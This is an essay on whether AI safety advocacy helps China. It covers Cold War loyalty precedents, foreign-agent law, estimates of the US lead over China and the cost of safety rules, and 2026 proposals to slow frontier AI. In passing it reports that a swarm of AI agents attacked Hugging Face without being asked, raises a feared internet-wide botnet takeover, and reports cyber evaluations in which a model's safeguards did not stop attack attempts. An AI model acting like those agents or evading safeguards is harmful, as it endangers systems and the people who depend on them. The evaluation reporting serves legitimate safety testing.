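# The charge that AI safety advocacy helps China, and its Cold War precedents

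## What it means to say that AI safety advocates help China

AI safety advocates want governments or companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards or slower development. They focus mostly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and their development. Their opponents in the United States often reply that anything that holds back American developers helps China. Some go further and claim that the advocates want to help China, or that Beijing funds their campaigns. During the Cold War, scholars of Asia, social scientists and supporters of arms control faced much the same suspicion, usually of helping Moscow.

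In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, a commentary that the Daily Caller News Foundation distributed in December 2025, James Erwin writes that effective altruists "think we should let China win the AI race." He likens them to hippies who hoped to get along with the Soviet Union by destroying American nuclear weapons. Erwin directs innovation policy at Americans for Tax Reform, a Washington group that campaigns for lower taxes. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. According to Fortune (2025), the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the movement, and some of its members came to rank preventing catastrophes, such as rogue AI, above short-term causes.

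Erwin mostly argues about consequences. He contends that licensing schemes, layers of oversight and international agreements would delay American firms and raise their costs while China "surges ahead with state-backed investment." He calls this result ironic, which implies that safety advocates don't want it and so conflicts with his title. He also questions the movement's allegiance. He reads its statement of principles as ranking all mankind above family and neighbors, and he accuses its adherents of trying to "sell out our sovereignty." He writes that donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, and he names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also gave heavily to Joe Biden. This money is American, and Erwin doesn't allege that China funds or instructs anyone.

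Statements like Erwin's can contain three separate claims. The policy charge is that a safety measure would help China overtake the United States, whatever its authors intend. The influence charge is that a foreign government funds, directs or steers the advocates. The loyalty charge is that the advocates put some other interest above their own country's. Erwin makes the policy and loyalty charges, but because he mentions both Chinese gains and hidden networks of funding, a quick reader could easily think he makes the influence charge as well.

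### The people accused

The people accused of helping China have different aims. Some want binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI, such as the licensing regime that Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed. Some want a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, up to a complete pause. Others oppose data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, many of them mainly because of electricity bills, water or noise. A person can hold any one of these positions without the others. For example, a supporter of licensing may want more data centers, and a resident who opposes a nearby data center may be unaware of the concern that AI could threaten human survival.

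Commentators still conflate these camps. A Townhall column moves within a few lines from "AI doomerism" to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centers, which it compares to an Olympic runner napping on the track, and then back to effective altruism. The confusion has some basis, because a person can belong to all three camps. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, for example, treats limits on data centers as one way to buy time for regulation. It concedes that a heavy tax in one country would push construction abroad and slow AI only modestly, so it proposes an international minimum tax.

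Shared funding makes the distinctions even harder to draw. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of "propaganda money" behind public hostility to AI. Fortune traced the money he had in mind largely to effective altruists.

### The policy charge and the contest over chips

Companies train a frontier model on tens of thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. A country's supply of these chips limits how many such models its companies can build and how many users they can serve. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to limit China's supply, though the Trump administration has since allowed some sales.

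The policy charge is a claim about relative speed. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months, and a safety measure delays them by *a* months and Chinese developers by *c* months. The lead is then *L* − (*a* − *c*). The measure helps China catch up if *a* is larger than *c*, but it puts China ahead only if *a* − *c* is larger than *L*. For example, if the lead is six months, a rule that delays American companies by three months and Chinese companies by one would leave a lead of four.

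Also, *c* is not always zero. Chinese developers learn from American models and publications, so a delay in American development can slow them too. An international agreement would raise *c* much more if each side had the technical means to verify that the other was complying.

To prove the policy charge, a critic would have to estimate these quantities for a particular measure. Erwin estimates none of them, although his view that the United States is winning "just barely" implies a small *L*. He also assumes that the two countries are in a race and that coming second would be a disaster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of that idea's success to the AI companies. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*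 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war." Wang and his peers stood to gain from the idea, which is a reason to check it, but it could still be true.

Proof that a policy helps China would not show why anyone supports it or who pays them. For example, a county board that rejects a data center to protect the local water supply may slightly shorten the American lead in AI without any member thinking about China.

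### The influence charge and the law of foreign agents

The influence charge concerns a relationship, and American courts have some experience testing such claims. Chief Judge William Pryor's (2026) opinion in *United States v. Romain* shows what evidence of such a relationship can look like. Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian whom Pryor identified as an asset of Russia's Federal Security Service, worked with the African People's Socialist Party, a Florida group. Ionov paid for the party's chairman to visit Moscow, asked the party to draft a petition and told it when to publish. He pledged $12,000 for a protest tour of four cities and sent $7,000. His colleagues then asked for links or a report showing where the protests took place and how many people attended. Party leaders published pro-Russian statements on request, and Ionov reported on the work to security service officers, one of whom supplied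 the money. The jury convicted four defendants of conspiring to act as unregistered foreign agents but acquitted them of actually acting as such agents. The appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2026.

China has directed Americans in similar ways. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal Chinese agent, in a case unrelated to AI. According to a WilmerHale briefing on Mondaq, she admitted that before she became mayor, she had helped run a news website for Chinese Americans at the direction of Chinese officials. The site carried articles disputing reports of abuses against the Uyghurs.

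Two federal laws cover relationships of this kind, and both require disclosure but don't forbid the work itself. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, in 1938. According to Matthew Barry's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), legislators were alarmed by Nazi propaganda and expected a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" to deter it. A person must register with the Justice Department if they act as the agent of a foreign principal and do certain kinds of work for that principal inside the United States, such as trying to influence officials or the public on a question of policy. Under the text in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, the agent must register within ten days and update the filing every six months. The filing must name every foreign principal, include copies of the contracts and list recent payments. A willful violation can bring five years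 in prison.

The other law is Section 951 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who agrees to work in the United States under a foreign government's "direction or control" without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years. FARA is broader, because its definition of an agent includes a person who acts at a foreign principal's "request" or for an intermediary that a foreign principal controls or largely finances. The principal can be a foreign company or charity as well as a government.

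Under both laws, agreement with a foreign government is not enough. In the Justice Department's *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, guidance from May 2020, the department's lawyers state that nobody has to register merely for holding views that coincide with a foreign country's interests, and that the First Amendment protects the expression of such views. They look instead at the dealings between the two parties:

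- whether the foreign principal approached particular people, and how specific its request was
- whether it paid or threatened them
- whether the position they took matched their own interests and convictions
- whether the contact was a single event or part of a continuing, coordinated relationship

In *United States v. Bijan Rafiekian* (2021), Judge James Wynn drew a similar line under Section 951. Prosecutors had accused Rafiekian, a business partner of the retired general Michael Flynn, of working for Turkey against an exiled Turkish preacher. Wynn held that sharing a foreign government's goals or acting in step with its interests does not make a person its agent unless he also agrees to take its direction. The foreign government must also be party to the agreement, though it need not supervise the work in detail. The court found enough evidence under that standard to support the jury's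 guilty verdict. It later affirmed an order for a new trial, according to Stanford Fair Use's *US v. Bijan Rafiekian* (2023).

The word "request" is the weak point in this scheme. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a guide to the law, calls the term very broad and finds little help in the one court decision that touches on it. The court placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea," and the Justice Department reads the word to require some power over the agent or some sense of obligation. Barry argues that definitions this loose invite politically influenced enforcement. He counts only seven prosecutions from 1966 to 2015, but the department has used the law much more since, and in September 2026 it issued a public reminder of the penalties.

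An American donor who lives in the United States is not a foreign principal, so the spending that Erwin describes would not trigger FARA even if all his figures are right. However, an American group that lobbied Congress at the request of a British foundation might have to register, even with no foreign government involved. If it failed to register, that would be a legal problem but not evidence of Chinese influence.

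Proving the influence charge does not settle either of the other two. Prosecutors in the Romain case did not have to show that the protests changed American policy or helped Russia. Taking foreign money does not prove disloyalty either. Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, took a loan of about $200,000 from Libya and lobbied American officials. In its guidance, the Justice Department accepts that he may sincerely have wanted better relations between the two countries, but still treats him as someone who should have registered.

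### The loyalty charge and the machinery of the early Cold War

The loyalty charge is the hardest to prove, because it concerns what a person would choose if the country's interests conflicted with something else. Good evidence would be a choice the person made knowing it was against the national interest. Critics of effective altruism usually cite its philosophy instead. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* describes a creed in which every sentient being, near or far, has the same moral claim on everyone. One can fairly object to that, but the creed gives China no special standing, and someone who thinks frontier AI endangers everyone can support a slowdown out of ordinary concern for Americans. Erwin could have used the title of *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the movement's online forum, as evidence, but the post argues that a runaway American lead might provoke Beijing into nuclear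 war.

People also make the loyalty charge against advocates whose policies would plainly hurt China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attacked President Trump's decision to let American firms sell AI chips to Chinese companies. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) responded to the speech by remarking that "domestic loyalties are divided," and attributed Amodei's position to Anthropic's commercial interests. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks close to effective altruism of pushing the Biden White House toward a hawkish line on Beijing. If the loyalty charge depended on the claim that an advocate's policies help China, Amodei's position on chips should have protected him from it.

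Proving a loyalty charge would not prove an influence charge either. Wynn wrote that a person does not become a foreign government's agent "by privately pledging allegiance," and he declined to apply Section 951 to "every wannabe emissary."

On March 21, 1947, early in the Cold War, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian employment in the executive branch and set up boards in each department to hear cases. The FBI checked names against its files and opened a field investigation when it found derogatory information. Boards could rely on informants whom the employee could not confront. At first the boards needed reasonable grounds to believe that a person was disloyal, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty was enough.

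Under the order, "sympathetic association" with a subversive organization also counted as a sign of disloyalty. To apply this test, the Attorney General published a list of such organizations without warning them or explaining how he chose them. Many were alleged to be fronts, organizations that look independent but answer to a party or government. State governments, defense contractors and hotels adopted the list for their own purposes. A clerk could lose his job because of his associations, even if nobody had shown that a foreign power had ever asked him to do anything. By the historian Robert Ferrell's count, the boards had screened more than four million people by mid-1952 and had dismissed or turned away 378. None of the dismissals led to the discovery of a spy. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the order with one that set a broader test, whether a person's employment was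 consistent with national security.

Congress ran its own inquiries. The House Un-American Activities Committee, which began as a temporary body in 1938 and lasted in various forms until 1975, investigated alleged subversion in government, the film industry and elsewhere. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, or SISS, did similar work from 1951 to 1977. Neither could convict or dismiss anyone, but they could compel witnesses to appear, question them in public about their friends and past memberships, and ask Congress to cite them for contempt if they refused to answer. Employers often fired witnesses as a result.

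Scientists and scholars who advised the government also risked losing their security clearances, which gave them access to classified information. Officials can withdraw a clearance without charging its holder with a crime. Losing a clearance was enough to end an adviser's work on nuclear weapons, since almost everything worth advising on was secret.

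## Kimi K3 and the cost of regulation, July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within hours it ranked first on a public leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a website that visitors see. Voters compare code samples without knowing which models wrote them. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, its 48-point lead means that voters prefer its code to Claude Fable 5's about 57 times in 100.

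David Sacks, who was no longer AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, responded the next day. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he called the result "concerning" and wrote that America was "tying itself in knots," citing bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks instead wanted "permissionless innovation," with measures targeted at particular risks.

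Sacks made the policy charge without the other two, though he did accuse some supporters of regulation of having commercial motives. He blamed "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture," meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because the United States had too much regulation. He disputed Sacks's interpretation of the government's tests of Chinese AI, but not the results, and suggested that Washington consider working with China on AI.

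Marcus is probably right about the past. Federal approval of new models was still a proposal when K3 came out, so it can't have slowed the American models that K3 beat. A ban on new data centers mostly limits the chips a company will have in a year or two. But Sacks can concede all this, because his warning was about the future. He could say that if Chinese developers have drawn close under light regulation, heavier regulation now would put the American lead at risk. That depends on how large the lead is and how much a given rule would shrink it.

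### How far behind K3 was

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, examined K3 with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run or modify it. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American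 models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The simulation is easier to attack than a real network, since nobody defends it and triggering an alarm has no consequences for the attacker.

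The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

K3 led in one skill but trailed badly in another, and it also trailed in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

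The assessment doesn't convert any of this into months, but estimates exist for other Chinese models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level overall with an American model from December 2025 and level on cyber skills with one from February 2026, which puts it roughly six months behind overall and four on cyber. In May, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, eight months behind, Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

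AISI ran its own comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) led his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, with that finding in the week of K3's release.

Estimates of how far K3 trails American models are informal. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks." *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz added that AI now advances more in a month than it used to, so a lead of fewer months isn't necessarily a smaller lead. He also reported that K3's preliminary score on a broad index of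 capabilities fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which is evidence against treating its leaderboard win as a sudden breakthrough that some recent American policy could have caused.

### Where the argument came from

American technology companies used China as an argument against regulation before the current AI boom. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri writes that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale Law School.

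Lawmakers first heard the AI version of the charge at length in 2023 and 2024, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers all 15 hours of testimony and identifies "AI nationalism" as one of three recurring themes. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area." Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned them not to copy Chinese regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens democracy.

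People outside the industry also made the argument, and some who made it did not oppose regulation. At the second hearing, in July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of grave threats from AI within two or three years, but argued that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values."

Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that firm rules would stall it. Dally told the senators that AI software can travel anywhere in the world "at the press of a button." If he was right, the United States would find it hard to keep a lead in software whatever Congress did.

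The dispute moved to the states in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

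In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that compared well with the best American ones. Sacks drew much the same lesson from it as he would from K3 eighteen months later. He wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had hobbled American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, which he thought it obviously would not.

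That March, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race," where he contrasted out-innovating China with "European-style regulations." The same month, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. According to Abiri, its supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it.

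### The case for worrying about small delays

The policy charge is most persuasive when it starts from the safety advocates' own view of AI, because people who expect AI to be very powerful have the most reason to mind a small delay. Suppose that AI will decide the balance of power between countries, and that AI systems will soon do much of the work of improving AI, so that whoever reaches that point first pulls further ahead each month. A four-month lead at the right moment could then become permanent, and losing one of those months to paperwork would be reckless.

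Conflicting state laws would add to the delay. Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, lists a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a Washington measure on digital likenesses, a California requirement to disclose training data, and a Utah rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI. Each requires different engineering and legal work, and a company with customers nationwide has to comply with all of them.

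Krishnan sets out the argument's assumptions as a decision tree, in which disaster follows only if AI improves itself rapidly, the race is close and safety rules meaningfully slow American developers. He puts little weight on self-improvement without human involvement. If AI advances gradually, he thinks, losing the race would leave America roughly in Europe's present position, which he calls "not that bad."

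The state laws he lists also apply more to businesses that use AI than to the training of the most capable models, so most of them are not frontier safety laws. They may well slow the spread of AI through the American economy, but a critic can't blame that on people who want frontier models tested for their ability to help build a biological weapon.

### What safety rules cost

In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much AI safety advocacy could help China. He began with compute, the total processing power of the chips in a country's data centers. By his count, America had ten times as much as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

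He then estimated the cost of following the rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These rules would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is 0.1% of $25 billion, his low-end guess for the cost of training GPT-6.

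People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost perhaps ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, which were third-party safety audits and chips that report their location. So an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times larger.

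His estimate that ten times the compute would give a lead of one to two years has not held up, since the 2026 estimates put the gap at about four to eight months. Chinese developers get more out of their chips than his ratio suggests, partly because they learn from American work. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness on the hardest attacks.

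The tenfold figure is harder to check. Abiri gives the same figure, citing a May 2025 commentary by Lennart Heim for RAND, a research organization, so it doesn't describe the summer of 2026. Since then American companies have kept building data centers, which would raise the ratio, and Washington has allowed some chip sales to China, which would lower it. The cost of safety rules is Alexander's own rough estimate, based mostly on what a few insiders told him.

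Krishnan accepts much of the essay but rejects the way it counts costs. He argues that a company can't separate its safety staff from everyone else, because they attend meetings, ask for changes and delay decisions. Facebook's legal department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, yet it burdened the business far more than that 2.5 percent share suggests. He also expects heavy compliance to put off talented young researchers, and expects rules to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

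This is a fair objection, because Alexander measured money and the race is about time. But Krishnan offers no measurement of his own, only an assertion about the strain at Facebook, and he concedes that the department probably also prevents enough harm to justify itself. He concludes only that the answer depends on the rule.

The table illustrates the loss in both compute and time, using Alexander's tenfold compute lead and a four-month time lead, the low end of AISI's range.

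| Measure | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2 percent to training cost | 10 times the compute | about 9.8 times |
| Rules add 10 percent to training cost | 10 times the compute | about 9.1 times |
| A three-month hold stops training | 4 months | 1 month |
| A three-month hold stops release, but training continues | 4 months | 4 months in the laboratory, 1 month on the market |

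People describe both the first and third rows as the cost of safety, but the first looks trivial and the third alarming. Suppose, as Alexander does, that ten times the compute is worth 12 to 24 months, and that equal percentage changes in compute are worth equal amounts of time. A 2 percent increase in cost then means a delay of three to six days, and a 10 percent increase means two weeks to a month. Ten separate rules that each added 10 percent would multiply the cost by about 2.6, which means a delay of five to ten months and would erase the lead. Alexander's conclusion holds for the bills whose costs he estimated, but not for every set of rules that might follow them.

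The effect of a hold depends on what it stops. The proposal Sacks was answering would block the release of a model that fails its tests. The company could keep training its next model while it fixed the problem, so its researchers need not fall behind. It would lose sales, which pay for later models, and its customers might turn to a Chinese rival. But the hold could also offset part of this harm, because Chinese developers couldn't distill the model without access to it.

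### Chips

Alexander argued that safety rules affect America's lead over China far less than the supply of chips does. He relied on projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If Chinese buyers kept smuggling American chips at their usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the United States also allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much.

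These ratios describe compute added in one year, while the tenfold lead describes all installed compute, so a drop from 10 to 9.8 is not quite comparable to a drop from 10 to 2. The two drops differ so much in size that this mismatch hardly matters. Under the projection, direct sales would reduce the US advantage in new compute by about four-fifths, and a 2 percent safety rule would reduce it by a fiftieth.

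Writers disagree about how much the controls have achieved so far. Abiri thinks they have done little to preserve the lead, since Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad and learned to get by with less of it. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one that cost American rivals roughly $100 million, though Abiri notes that its overall development cost was probably much higher. Alexander attributes most such claims of Chinese efficiency to bad accounting. Krishnan mentions that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to chips his biggest barrier, which is good evidence that the controls hurt.

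Sacks favors chip exports. In his statement to Axios about K3, he praised the president's "pro-export vision," and Astral Codex Ten cites reporting that he had questioned the Washington consensus against selling AI chips abroad. The case for exports is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will put less effort into making their own. Alexander replies that Beijing has wanted technological independence for decades and will use American chips while it develops Chinese ones. Mowshowitz calls it suicidal to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the compute to run them and build even better ones.

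People who want to protect the American lead can consistently oppose safety rules and support chip exports only if they believe that selling chips to China would slow Chinese chipmaking more than it would speed up Chinese AI. They should have to argue for that belief, because on the projections above, chip exports affect a much larger share of the lead than any safety bill does.

### China's rules for its own developers

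Axios summarized Sacks's point as a warning about approval gates that Beijing will never walk through, but Chinese companies need government approval at home. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment, file details of its algorithms with the authorities and keep the output in line with "core socialist values." Earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and the labeling of synthetic media.

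Abiri reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. That delay is longer than the whole lead in the illustration. Approvals then sped up. Regulators cleared more than 40 models in roughly the first half-year, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

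Regulators also loosened the rules before they took effect, dropping from the draft a general licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that no developer could have met. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks Beijing deliberately enforces its AI rules leniently to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Her view is compatible with Baidu's delay, since a government can be strict about what a chatbot says on politics and relaxed about nearly everything else.

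Sacks's "Obviously not" was therefore wrong if he meant that Beijing imposes no restraints on Chinese developers. He has a better point if he meant that it doesn't restrain dangerous capabilities, because the measures Abiri describes deal mainly with content and political control. An American company could spend months proving that its model won't help with cyberattacks, while a Chinese rival goes through weeks of review on whether its model criticizes the party.

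### Whether deregulation weakens security

Abiri goes further than most defenders of regulation, arguing that giving up safety rules to win the race makes a country less secure, whether or not it speeds up development. He says his opponents rely on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers significantly, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than careless development takes away.

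Abiri's evidence on the first assumption is good. The top American model's advantage on a leading chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times the compute and attracted far more private investment. The 2026 estimates in months also suggest a short lead. But this doesn't settle the matter in his favor, because a short lead reduces what deregulation could gain and also means that a given delay uses up a larger share of the lead. Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority might justify the trade if it brought a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect AI to improve itself think it would, and his discussion of how fast leads fade offers little to change their minds.

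On the second assumption, Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries. British financial startups that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40 percent sooner. The median time for the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 in recent years, after Congress set deadlines and provided money. These cases show that good rules can cause less delay than bad ones, but not that the delay would matter little in a race where the lead is a few months. A review of 9.9 months would outlast any lead that CAISI or AISI measured in 2026. Some of the evidence that Abiri presents as specific to AI is not about AI. The survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth concerned digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

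The third assumption matters most for his claim, and the tests of K3 allow a partial check of it. American rules can't control what Moonshot releases, and anyone can now download a model without American safeguards that attempted cyberattacks when asked. Loosening American rules would add little danger from abilities at K3's level because those abilities are already publicly available.

With their safeguards off, the best American models could fully exploit about half of the browser flaws on which K3 failed every time. The versions that companies offer to the public keep the safeguards on. If companies removed the safeguards, criminals and hostile governments would get those abilities now instead of in perhaps four to seven months, when open-weight models might catch up. Banks, hospitals and software makers can use those months to fix the flaws first. A policy that gave up the safeguards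 to lengthen the American lead would therefore lose some of the protection the lead provides.

This supports Abiri only if companies would drop their safeguards without a law. They have commercial and legal reasons to keep many of them, and the American models in CAISI's tests had safeguards without any federal approval process. But voluntary promises have a mixed record. The large developers promised the White House they would adopt tools for tracing AI-generated images and video, and Abiri describes their adoption as sporadic at best. Deregulation weakens security when a rule would have made a company take a precaution it would otherwise skip. It makes little difference if the company would have taken the precaution anyway, or if a foreign open-weight model already gives everyone the ability that the precaution would restrict.

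## The call to slow frontier AI, September 2026

Twelve days after Moonshot released K3, more than a thousand employees of American AI companies asked Washington to help create ways to slow AI down. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown. Anticipating the charge that this would help China, he said American companies should slow down only by as much as they lead China. American officials made the charge anyway, while Chinese commentators accused him of trying to hold China back.

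### The employees' letter

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. A day later it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

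The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research," meaning that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. They found it hard to predict how much this would speed up AI development. They added that society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight, in a sentence reposted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). According to The Next Web, they called on Washington to back international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted tools for a slowdown in case it ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

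The signers asked for an international effort because they thought slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all held back. The same reasoning applies between countries, so the signers had conceded much of what the policy charge assumes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development.

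### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow frontier AI immediately. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next ones. He also cited a July test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

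Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He likened studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough to study. An extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, he said, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

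He did not propose to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
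2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The condition about China applies to the second step. Shultz (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party." If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

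Amodei coupled this condition with demands on Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked the government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers in other countries. He also wanted action against unauthorized distillation and better security at the AI companies. Anthropic had asked for much of this before it called for a slowdown. In May it urged policymakers to tighten controls on computing power and disrupt distillation, so that democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028.

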